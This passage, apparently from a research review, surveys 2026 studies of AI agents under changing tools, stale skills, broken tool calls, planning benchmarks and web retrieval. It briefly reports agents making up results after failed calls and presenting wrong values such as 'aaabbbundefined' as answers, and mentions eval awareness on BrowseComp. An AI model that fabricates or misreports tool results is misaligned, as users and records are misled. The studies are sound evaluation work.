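- altering a calculation, for example from multiplying by 0.5 to multiplying by 0.1
- reversing the order in which two tools depend on each other

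Both trained models lost accuracy, but the model trained by imitation generally lost more. It relied on familiar names instead of the descriptions. When a tool named its replacement, the model trained by reinforcement learning switched to it, while the model trained by imitation often continued as if the call had worked and made up a result. Both models did badly when the order of two tools was reversed, and often followed the old order even though the documentation gave the new one.

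Late in training, the imitator's accuracy was 50.4 points lower with the forbidden tool than with unchanged tools, 45.3 points lower with the redirected tool and 28.0 points lower with the reversed order. Before this training, the model lost 29.8, 8.5 and 8.5 points, respectively. A model that starts with a lower score can lose fewer points, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm done by training.

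Making altered examples 30% of the training data reduced the losses to 4.1, 5.3 and 9.8 points. Some of the added examples involved redirected tools, so the model had trained on at least one of the kinds of change in the test. Leading models train on a far wider range of tools than this one did, and the study cannot show whether they behave the same way.

### The same website in six designs

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, March 2026) makes the same kind of comparison on web pages. It uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs ranging from the early web to the present. The content and the 231 goals stay the same, while the layout, the code and some of the steps change. One old design has the search box at the bottom of the page, and the modern shop has pop-up advertisements. People completed about 97% of the tasks.

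The agents used small open models and failed most tasks in every design. How much the design mattered depended on how they read the page. These are the results for Qwen-3 VL 8B:

| What the model reads | Worst design | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| Page code | 20.4% | 27.8% |
| Accessibility tree | 19.4% | 27.5% |
| Screenshot with numbered marks | 2.6% | 21.4% |

The same model was much less stable when it worked from screenshots. With screenshots, it did worst on the oldest design, which few users will need an agent to operate. With text, it did worst on the modern design, which has more complicated code.

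Training on a single design made this worse. Before training, a smaller model, Qwen-3 4B, scored 22.0% on the oldest design and 18.8% on the modern one. After training on the oldest design alone, it scored 23.0% and 9.7%, respectively. Training on five designs raised its score on a sixth, which it had not seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%.

Written plans worked better after the redesigns than recorded clicks did. To produce training examples, people corrected a plan for each goal while using only one design, and an agent then followed that plan in all six, completing 757 of 768 tasks. The agent also received the expected result, so this does not measure what it could do alone, but it suggests that "find the article, then check its date" remains a good instruction after the buttons have moved.

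Ishmam and Marino did not test any frontier models. The high computer-use scores of 2026 came from much stronger agents, so these experiments give little indication of how far a redesign would lower those scores.

### Saved instructions that go out of date

Many agents keep skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task. An agent may write them from experience or receive them from a person. If a skill names a tool that no longer exists, following it can be worse than working without it.

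Qiao and colleagues tested four automatic methods of writing skills on their six toolset versions, using DeepSeek-V3.2. All four helped on the first version, but on the third and fifth, the agent did worse with skills from one method, AutoSkill, than with no skills. For some tasks, the best route had become longer or costlier. On the third version, agents with skills from AutoSkill or another method, EvoSkill, solved none of these tasks, while the agent without skills had an efficiency score of 11.1%. One perfect result in nine tasks would produce that score, so the group may have been very small.

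They also started with one library of skills and compared three ways of looking after it:

| Treatment of the library | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| Rebuild it for each version | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Update only what needs changing | 36.8% | 40.8% |

Neglecting the library lowered scores by only one to three points compared with the best treatment. For GPT-5.5, rebuilding the library was slightly worse than leaving it alone, perhaps because a rebuild discards advice that still works. These agents also had a manager program, STEWARD, that searched for current tools during the task. Neglect might lower scores more for an agent that has only its old instructions.

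### How often real interfaces change

The published rates range from 3% to more than half, largely because the studies counted different things over different periods. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers in the official Model Context Protocol registry. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent identical requests to 59 tools on 16 servers eleven times over eleven weeks. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) checked 49 programming skills against the software and web addresses they mention.

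| Source | What could change | Period | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | A server's description in the registry | 30 days | 3.3% |
| Bharti | The registry text that a security audit reads | 89 days | 19.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | A tool's responses to fixed requests | 11 weeks | 7 of 59 |
| Liu and colleagues | A tool's definition, or its existence | First to latest version | 54.6% |
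| Fan and colleagues | At least one fact that a skill relies on | Since someone wrote the skill | 22 of 49 |

The last two rows have no fixed period, so they can't be turned into monthly rates. Bharti's figures do have one, and they show that change is concentrated. About 1.5% of registry entries changed on a typical day. If each day's changes had fallen on servers at random, 73% of entries would have changed within 89 days, nearly four times the real figure. A few servers must therefore change again and again while most stay as they are. An agent's exposure depends heavily on which servers it uses. (The registry grew more than fivefold during the study, so the 89-day figure rests on fewer servers than the 30-day one.)

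Seven tools began to respond differently even though Chen and colleagues kept every server's recorded version number fixed. Three were weather tools with ordinary content updates. A fourth recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and by day 55 its answers no longer matched the originals at all. The other three changed the format of their error messages after a reinstallation brought in a newer version of a shared component. The new format could affect an agent that reads error messages to correct its calls, although the tools' descriptions had not changed.

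Fan and colleagues also collected 107 real changes from public software registries and change logs to test programs that look for outdated skills. The collection includes examples such as new package versions and moved addresses, but it is not a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate how often such changes occur.

The kind of change matters as much as the rate. Liu and colleagues found that rewritten descriptions and added tools were the most common changes in the version histories they examined and among the most harmful in their experiment.

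### What documentation, validation and error messages can repair

Developers have an obvious reply to these experiments, which is that good software should catch most of the errors. For small models, the evidence largely supports them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a repair program that needs no retraining. It works in three steps:

1. A validator checks whether the call names an available tool and fills in the required fields correctly.
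2. If the name is missing, the model chooses again from the list of tools.
3. The model receives its faulty call, a clean description of the tool and a list of the errors, and gets one chance to correct the call.

With this program, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-Bench and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. It recovered 19 of the 22 DICE tasks and 33 of the 45 BFCL tasks that it had newly failed, and the program broke none of the calls that had been right before the changes. The program also fixed 10 DICE tasks and 12 BFCL tasks that the model had failed with the original tools, so part of the gain was unrelated to drift. Asking the model again without information about the error raised the scores by only one or two points. The repairs increased the text that the model had to process by about a third on DICE-Bench and by nearly half on BFCL.

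The unrepaired scores come from a single call, so they probably overstate the loss for an agent that can read the error message and try again.

Clear documentation may prevent many of the errors. In separate runs without repairs, Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.0% on the altered BFCL tasks when its initial instructions included the clean tool description, compared with 64.0% without it. The repair program did not help every model equally. Llama-4-Scout's score rose only from 63.5% to 66.5%, and the model recovered only one of its 11 newly failed tasks, because it kept leaving out the tool's name.

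In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model with only half a billion parameters the same facts about its tools either in prose or in a strict machine-readable format. The strict format reduced invalid calls from 5.39 to 3.72 per run, but valid calls that did not help with the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Detailed error messages brought no further improvement. The model solved no tasks under any condition, so the experiment cannot show whether the strict format or the error messages help an agent complete tasks.

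After the tools changed, the stronger models in Liu and colleagues' experiment made more errors of a kind that a validator would miss. Their errors in planning and in interpreting results rose by about a third, while badly formed calls and wrong tool choices did not increase significantly. The agent that searched one pair of stations, for example, had made a valid call. Giving GPT-5.4 a memory component raised its score on the altered tools from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half the loss, and having it reflect on its work raised the score to 6.60. But Liu and colleagues tried these additions only on the altered tools, and the additions might have raised the score on the original tools just as much.

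Fan and colleagues found that a model repairs saved skills far more often when given a precise diagnosis. It repaired 10% of the skills in one attempt when told only that a skill was out of date, and 78% when told which fact was outdated and where it appeared. Finding the fault is harder. Their checking program flagged 14 of the 49 real skills, of which at least 12 were out of date, but it missed 10 other outdated skills. It also had trouble with changes to login methods, where naming the fault led to no successful repairs in three cases.

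The hardest changes to catch are those that leave the interface unchanged. Chen and colleagues secretly replaced tools with versions that had the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of 16 tasks. Comparing the tools' outputs with earlier recorded ones reduced the number of affected tasks to 9. The benchmark counted all 16 tasks as successes, with and without this check.

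## Experiments on planning and on plans that break mid-task

An agent can fail a long task by making a bad plan, carrying out a good plan badly, or finding no other route when a step fails. Recovering from failed steps now looks like the weakest of these three skills. On planning problems where nothing changes after the start, the best language models solve about as many tasks as the best dedicated planning programs. When researchers break tools partway through a task, scores drop sharply, and agents cope worst when a broken tool returns a wrong value instead of an error message. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5, date from mid-2026 or earlier, so the results do not cover GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

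### Fixed problems

In classical planning, a program receives a complete description of a small world: the objects in it, the available actions, what each action requires and changes, the starting state and the goal. It has to produce a list of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard example, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time.

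Language models used to be bad at planning. PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, became a common test. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps, but models at the time could not solve them reliably. Some early models solved none of them once researchers replaced the meaningful names with random ones. Several influential papers concluded that language models match familiar patterns and cannot plan.

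Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reached the opposite conclusion using much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had to write out the whole plan without tools, and a separate program checked it step by step. The conventional planners, two of which had won at that competition, had 30 minutes per task.

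| Solver | Solved with meaningful names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks depends on the mix of domains. It solved 44 tasks in the Childsnack domain, where Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but only 16 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Choosing the best of the three conventional planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any model did. The models also need far more computing power than the planners, and the test accepts any valid plan, however roundabout. Still, the old finding no longer holds for problems of this kind.

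The last column shows how much the models depend on the ordinary meanings of words. A model can infer a good deal about how an action called "drive" and an object called "truck" fit together from their names. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string but kept the logic unchanged, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. GPT-5 then solved about a quarter fewer tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer.

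Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized the puzzle anyway. It could identify Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules alone. It consistently recognized four of the eight domains and never the other four. It lost seven tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. If memory of familiar puzzles explained its score, it should have lost much more in the domains it didn't recognize.

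### Plans that need information first

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents travel and shopping tasks in which they have to look up the facts themselves. In a travel task, the agent uses nine tools to search for transport, hotels, attractions and restaurants, then writes a minute-by-minute schedule within a budget. Some obstacles appear only in the search results, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day. In a shopping task, the cheapest basket may contain a more expensive item because that item makes a coupon valid.

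These were the leading results in January 2026, with each model at its highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Travel: feasibility score | Travel: fully correct plans | Shopping: right products | Shopping: fully correct baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 35.0% | 84.8% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 22.7% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 18.9% | 80.4% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 5.9% | 80.6% | 51.7% |

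GPT-5.2 got 44.6% of tasks fully right when the two kinds count equally. With its reasoning switched off, it got 4.5%.

Modest error rates on each requirement are enough to explain most of the gap between agents' scores on individual requirements and their share of fully correct plans. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude that agents struggle to combine individually correct choices into a coherent whole. The feasibility score covers eight areas, such as opening hours and total cost, and a fully correct plan has to pass all eight and also meet every personal request. GPT-5.2 averaged an 88.5% pass rate across the eight areas and met all the personal requests in 83.3% of tasks. If failures in these nine requirements were independent, at most 31% of its plans would be fully correct (0.885^8 × 0.833), which is slightly below the actual figure.

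Two later projects, *HyperMCTS* (2026) and *HGM-Dual* (2026), use DeepPlanning to test better search procedures and harnesses around a fixed model. Any improvement comes from orchestration, so it would not be evidence against the claim that agents plan poorly without orchestration.

### Scoring the plan apart from its execution

A failed run on DeepPlanning could still come from a bad plan or from careless searching. *Agent Planning Benchmark* avoids this ambiguity by grading only the plans. In one setting, the model writes a complete plan before acting. In another, it sees the agent's actions and the tools' outputs so far, then chooses the next one to three actions. A language model judges whether each plan would work.

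| Model | Complete plans judged correct | Next actions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |

All 12 models did worse at complete plans. The two columns use different cases, but complete plans were also harder when the settings were compared on 300 matched samples. The gap is small for GPT-5 and very large for GPT-4o, so the apparent general weakness in planning ahead may have been largely limited to older models.

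Better plans also led to better results. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an open Qwen model revised their plans using the benchmark's diagnoses, all three did better on 400 tool-use tasks. On live websites, by contrast, Aghzal and colleagues found that small models failed most tasks even with a human plan. The results probably differ because calling a well-documented tool is easier than finding the right button, so the outcome of tool-use tasks depends more on the plan.

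A good planner also has to recognize when no plan can work, so the benchmark includes impossible tasks that a model should decline. When the researchers removed a necessary tool, GPT-5 declined 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. When the user left out essential information, even GPT-5 declined only 40% of the time.

### Blocking the route

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) blocks tools that an agent needs and tests whether it finds another way. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks. In each, the agent starts with one or more pieces of information, such as an order number, and has to obtain another, such as a refund status, by passing the result of one tool to the next. Every task takes at least five tool calls.

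Only 185 of the library's 1,665 tools work normally. Another 925 are unreliable variants whose descriptions mention the fault. The remaining 555 are stand-ins for blocked tools, three for each working one. The agent never sees the full list. On each of up to 100 turns, it can search for tools, call one it has already found, or give a final answer. It can search forward, for tools that accept the information it has, or backward, for tools that produce the information it wants.

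With nothing blocked, the models differed widely:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.1% | 11 |

Weaker models searched mostly forward, looking for calls they could make next. They rarely searched backward from the answer to find what they would need just before it. Models that searched backward more often tended to solve more tasks.

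In the blocked version, the researchers choose tools that lie on working routes and replace them in the search results. Every model faces the same replacements, and each task keeps at least one working route. The replacements come in three kinds:

- a tool that looks right but returns an error message when called
- a tool that looks right but returns a wrong value, such as a refund status of "tuna"
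- a tool with a related but different function, which a careful reader can tell from its description

GPT-5.4's score fell from 51.90% to about 30% when the researchers left roughly one route open, and to 11.36% when the only open route was the longest one. The other models in this comparison also did worse as the researchers blocked more routes, and worse still when only the longest remained.

Some of the drop from 30% to 11.36% probably reflects the ordinary difficulty of a longer task, not failure to recover. An agent on the longest route has more steps to get right, and accuracy drops on longer tasks even when nothing is blocked. To isolate recovery, the experiment would need a second group of agents given the same long route from the start, with the blocked tools missing and no broken stand-ins in the search results. The difference between the two groups would measure how much accuracy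 agents lose from having to detect the fault and change course.

### One task from start to finish

In the first task of the set, an accounting team knows only the number of a delivery attempt and wants to know which account paid for the purchase. One working route has eight calls:

1. The delivery attempt leads to a shipment.
2. The shipment leads to an order.
3. The order leads to a return request.
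4. The return request leads to an internal review.
5. The review leads to a refund.
6. The refund leads to a payment authorization.
7. The authorization leads to the original payment attempt.
8. The payment attempt leads to the account number.

Nothing in the request mentions a return or a refund. The agent has to discover that the after-sales records connect the order to the payment.

In a run with blocked tools, GPT-5.4 got as far as the authorization. It then took a different branch and found the customer's payment method, which was also correct. It called a tool that finds an account number from a payment method, but received a message that the service was temporarily unavailable. It then tried another tool with almost the same name, which returned "aaabbbundefined", and gave that as the account number.

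The agent had used only 30 of its 100 turns. It responded sensibly to the error message by trying a substitute, but it accepted a value that any accountant would have seen was not an account reference. The plan was good almost to the end, and the run failed because the agent did not check the result.

### Why agents did not find the other route

GPT-5.4's other failures rarely looked like this one. Liu and colleagues count a tool call as progress if it produces something that at least one working route needs. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures when nothing was blocked, the agent made some progress, then took a useless step and never made progress again. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed this way almost as often.

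Before 78.0% of the useless calls in failed runs, the agent had already retrieved at least one tool that would have helped. With blocking, the share was 71.1%. The agents tended to use tools from their latest searches, while the helpful one had often appeared several searches earlier. Forgetting is only part of the explanation, because after an agent had gone off course, a helpful tool appeared again in a recent search about half the time, and the agent often still did not use it.

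Models that got lost ended their runs in different ways. GPT-5.4 usually gave up, even though its instructions said that a solution existed. Among the failures that Liu and colleagues classified, it gave up in 77.3% of those with nothing blocked and 80.6% of those with blocking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B more often gave a wrong value as the answer, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching until it ran out of turns. Giving up is the least harmful to a user, since a wrong account number presented confidently could end up in financial records.

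Whenever an agent gave a wrong final answer in the blocked version, the researchers told it that the answer appeared incorrect and that it should keep exploring, up to five times. This is a generous test, because a user often wouldn't know that the answer was wrong. Even so, most models gained less than five percentage points, which suggests that stopping too early was not the main problem.

### Error messages and silent errors

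Liu and colleagues found that, when the same tools were blocked, wrong values lowered accuracy more than error messages or misleading tools did for every model they compared. The agents never passed an error message to another tool as data, but GPT-5.4 passed on wrong values from blocked tools 55.9% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B did so 75.5% of the time. Misleading tools had little effect on accuracy because the models read their descriptions and avoided using them. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which has more than 15,000 test cases, likewise found that models with high scores on working tools did much worse with faulty ones, especially when the tools' outputs had changed.

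These tests do not show whether the agent missed the error or saw it and failed to respond. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing and recovering separately. He tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in areas such as travel booking and file handling, and made one tool malfunction once during each run. The fault was a timeout, a tool that disappeared, a renamed field or a wrong value in the usual format. The models were all from 2025 or earlier and included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

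| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed field | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The top row is the baseline for the others. Agents reported a problem in about a quarter of the runs in which the tool had worked, so part of the 58.8% is false alarms. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A timeout made almost no difference, but without this baseline it would seem to ruin 40% of runs. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

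The wrong values look harmless in the last column because it shows only what the agent did to the system. An agent that reads a false fuel level and reports it to the user leaves the system in the correct state, so the run counts as a success.

Noticing a fault was also weakly related to recovering from it. Each model family included one model that reasons at length before acting and one that does not. The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered equally well. A language model judged from the agents' words whether they had noticed a fault, so an agent that changed course without mentioning the fault could count as having missed it. This makes the result for reasoning models less certain than the gap between error messages and wrong values.

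Kraishan instructed the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected, but they detected no more faults than before.

### Retry, switch or stop

An agent should retry after a temporary fault, switch tools after a permanent one, and stop when a fault leaves no other option. If a benchmark produces faults at random, an agent that always retries can look skilful by luck. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fixes in advance which of the three responses a task requires. If a tool is blocked, it stays blocked for the whole task, and the agent can succeed only by switching to an equivalent tool.

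They compared seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly in customer service. Of the 70 combinations of model and task set, 69 had lower scores with faults. These are three of the models on two of the sets:

| Model | Phone support, no faults | Phone support, faults | Function calling, no faults | Function calling, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 71.1% | 81.5% | 54.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 89.5% | 68.4% | 77.5% | 38.5% |
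| Qwen3-235B | 36.8% | 25.4% | 59.5% | 26.0% |

The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, had the largest loss, at 46.7 points. The conditions were harsh: each call to an unblocked tool had a 40% chance of going wrong until the task reached its limit of five random faults. That failure rate is more than most companies would tolerate in a service. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) made only 10% of tool calls fail at random, and scores still fell noticeably at every task length and level of difficulty.

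The agents failed partly because they lacked information. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a memory that listed equivalent tools, some rules for recovery, and how often earlier attempts had recovered from each kind of fault. Its success rate under faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining, compared with 64.3% when nothing failed. After they trained the model on tasks with faults and with the memory available, it scored 40.8% with the memory and 26.4% without it. The memory is a form of orchestration, and after each task it received the true outcome, which may never be available to a deployed agent.

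The published scores cover tasks that call for another try or a different tool. They exclude impossible tasks because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. This gap matters because GPT-5.4 tends to give up in PlanBench-XL, and giving up would be the right behavior on an impossible task.

### When the reliable tool changes mid-session

A fault can also occur midway through a long session, after an agent has settled into a habit. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents handled scheduling requests for 90 turns, using three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked reliably at any time. The reliable group could change at set points without any announcement or change to the tools' descriptions, so the agent could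 find out only from failed calls.

The hardest change was to a group that had never worked before:

| Model | Turns completed after the change | Turns that never tried the working group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 34% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 did well mainly because it kept calling several groups at once. Only about a quarter of its calls went to the group that worked. The extra calls do little harm when the task is to look up a calendar, but they would be dangerous with tools that send payments or make bookings.

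Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. He scored each session by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so an agent that always switched at once would score close to 1. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.38 to 0.74, so the stronger models could adapt but did not do so by default. The two weaker models hardly improved. The instruction probably succeeded where Kraishan's failed because a failed call in this test gives a clear signal, and the agent only needs to be told how to respond. An agent given a general request to check each result isn't told what a wrong value looks like.

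### Do small errors explain it?

A sceptic could say that none of this concerns planning, and that long tasks fail only because small errors add up, so agents need only become more careful. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but cannot repair a mistake completes a 100-step task just 37% of the time (0.99^100).

Some of the evidence fits the idea that separate small errors add up over a long task. Accuracy in PlanBench-XL falls as the shortest solution gets longer, and the low share of perfect itineraries in DeepPlanning is about what such errors would produce. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues) found that agents did much worse than people on exploration tasks that can take more than 400 tool calls.

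Other results are hard to reconcile with it. Several models in the classical planning study wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729. With a 1% chance of an irreparable error at each step, a plan that long would succeed about three times in 100 million. To have an even chance of success, the model would have to get each step right 99.96% of the time. Many of those steps repeat a simple pattern, and a reasoning model can correct mistakes before it writes its final plan, so this figure is weak evidence of how reliable an agent would be with live tools. But the long plans do show that length alone doesn't make these models fail.

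PlanBench-XL provides more telling evidence from a small check in which Qwen3-8B solved 86% of tasks that needed a single tool call. If the full tasks were just five to nine such calls in a row, it should have solved between 26% and 47% of them, but it solved none. The one-call requests name both the information available and the information wanted, whereas the full tasks require the agent to plan the stages in between. Qwen3-8B is a weak model, and nobody ran the same check on a strong one.

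The calculation also assumes that a mistake is final. In PlanBench-XL, however, a useless call uses one of 100 turns and changes nothing else. GPT-5.4's errors added up because it didn't repair them, even though it used only 23 turns on average and so usually had plenty left to go back and choose again.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, instead measures performance on long tasks by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. If a model had a constant chance of a fatal error per minute of work, the tasks it completed 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completed 50% of the time, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. Kwa, West and colleagues, who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a ratio closer to a fifth, so success fell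 more gradually with length than a constant error rate predicts. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a model fails some short ones and completes some long ones. Horizons have lengthened a great deal since those early-2025 models, but most of the underlying tasks are software work in which the tools function normally. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can make and carry out a plan, but weak evidence of how it will respond when a tool returns nonsense such as "aaabbbundefined".

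## Comparisons of retrieval with and without orchestration

By September 2026, the best single agents could answer about nine in ten questions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Having several copies of one model work together on each question typically raises scores by two to five points. Agents therefore no longer need a purpose-built search procedure to find hard facts online, although one still helps a little. There is less evidence on how well agents search their own records, and it is less favorable.

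### Five ways a search can fail

An agent may need a fact from the web, a passage from a long text it already has, a tool from a catalogue, or something from the records of its earlier work. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, imagines a debugging assistant that works on the same software for a week. Suppose its user asks "Why did that crash?" and the answer is in an error log from two sessions ago. The search can fail in five ways:

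- The assistant doesn't search at all and guesses from the code in front of it.
- It searches badly, using the user's own words, which match other sentences about crashes.
- The search tool misses the log, perhaps because the harness saved it in pieces too short to make sense.
- The assistant stops early, at the log of a different crash.
- It finds the right log but ignores it, and repeats the fix that failed last time.

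The same failures occur with web pages, long texts and tools. On PlanBench-XL, for example, GPT-5.4 often did not use a helpful tool that its searches had already found.

Developers use several kinds of orchestration to prevent them:

| Addition | What it does | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Query planning | Breaks the question into searches before the first one | Searching badly |
| Repeated search | Keeps the agent searching until it meets a fixed condition | Not searching, stopping early |
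| Subagents | Give parts of the search to helpers with their own contexts | Stopping early, ignoring what was found |
| Re-ranking | Has a second program reorder the results by usefulness | Missing the item |
| Context resets | Clear out old material, often keeping notes | Ignoring what was found |
| A checker | Compares the answer with the sources | Stopping at a wrong answer |

Researchers can measure how much orchestration contributes to retrieval only by testing one model on the same questions with and without it. Most published search scores come from comparisons of different models, so they can show whether agents have become good at searching but not why.

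### BrowseComp since 2025

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 with 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. A question might ask for a novelist who trained as a vet, was born in a port and shared a publisher with a certain poet. Each clue fits many people, but an agent with the right name can confirm it in a few searches.

At the launch, GPT-4o with a browsing tool answered 1.9% of the questions. Deep Research, a system that OpenAI had trained for long investigations on the web, answered 51.5%. The way OpenAI built the test makes GPT-4o's result look worse. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT could not solve their questions, with or without browsing. They also checked an early version of Deep Research. The two systems also used different models, so the gap combines the effects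 of a better model, special training and much more searching, and does not measure orchestration.

Scores rose quickly after that. The 2025 figures below come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, and most of the later ones come from Steel.dev, which collects results that companies report.

| System | Reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | April 2025 | 51.5% |
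| ChatGPT agent | By November 2025 | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 85.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |

Pessimistic assessments have become badly outdated. The November 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* called web-scale reasoning a major unsolved problem and described success on complete tasks as close to zero. By then, ChatGPT agent was answering more than two-thirds of BrowseComp questions correctly.

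Even a single agent usually gets some help from its harness. Opus 5 ran with a feature that summarized its context whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. (A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word.) The best evidence of what a model can do without such help comes from Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It scored 90.4% without context management and 91.2% with automatic summaries, a difference of about ten questions.

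The method of handling earlier work mattered more for an older model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In February 2026, it scored 69.0% when the harness condensed that work and 78.6% when the harness discarded it. Kimi K3's larger context window, which holds a million tokens, may explain why it depends less on the method.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how some answers have also leaked onto the web through papers and blog posts. Anthropic later improved its leak detection and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's single-agent and multi-agent scores by 0.24 points each, so the leaks found in that recheck had inflated the results only slightly. Other companies may check less carefully.

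A more important limitation is that every BrowseComp question has an answer that the agent can check against the question's clues. Someone researching a supplier or a medical treatment has no such check. An agent that stops at the first plausible source could do worse on those jobs than its BrowseComp score suggests.

### The same documents for every agent

An agent's score on the live web depends partly on the search engine. BrowseComp-Plus (Chen, Ma and colleagues, August 2025) removes that influence by giving every agent the same 830 questions from BrowseComp and the same collection of about 100,000 web documents. Researchers can then change only the retriever, the program that picks documents in response to a query.

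GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25, an old method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a retriever that compares the meanings of texts, it answered 70.1%. Changing the retriever removed about a third of GPT-5's failures, so those failures are weak evidence of how well it plans a search or recognizes an answer.

In November 2025, Anthropic used the same documents to test context management. In one setup, the harness deleted old search results as new ones arrived. In the other, the model could also save notes and start again with an empty context.

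| Model | Old results deleted | Notes and fresh contexts added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.6% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 54.7% |

The two larger models answered 44 and 57 more questions with the additions. Haiku answered only 18 more, which could be chance, since Anthropic ran each setup once. A small model may also write less useful notes, in which case the benefit of this kind of orchestration depends on the model's ability. The fresh contexts may have let the models read more in total, so part of the gain could come from longer searches.

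Grading can affect scores as much as some of these additions. When Anthropic regraded GPT-5's existing answers with new instructions for the grader, the score rose from 70.1% to 72.9%, about half as large a gain as Opus 4.5 got from notes and fresh contexts. Anthropic used the same grader for all its own runs, so the comparison in the table is still fair.

### One agent or a team

Seven models from 2026 have public BrowseComp scores for both a single agent and several agents working together. R&D World lists the pairs of scores for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The pairs for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's reports, and the other three come from Steel.dev.

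| Model | One agent | Several agents | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 14% |
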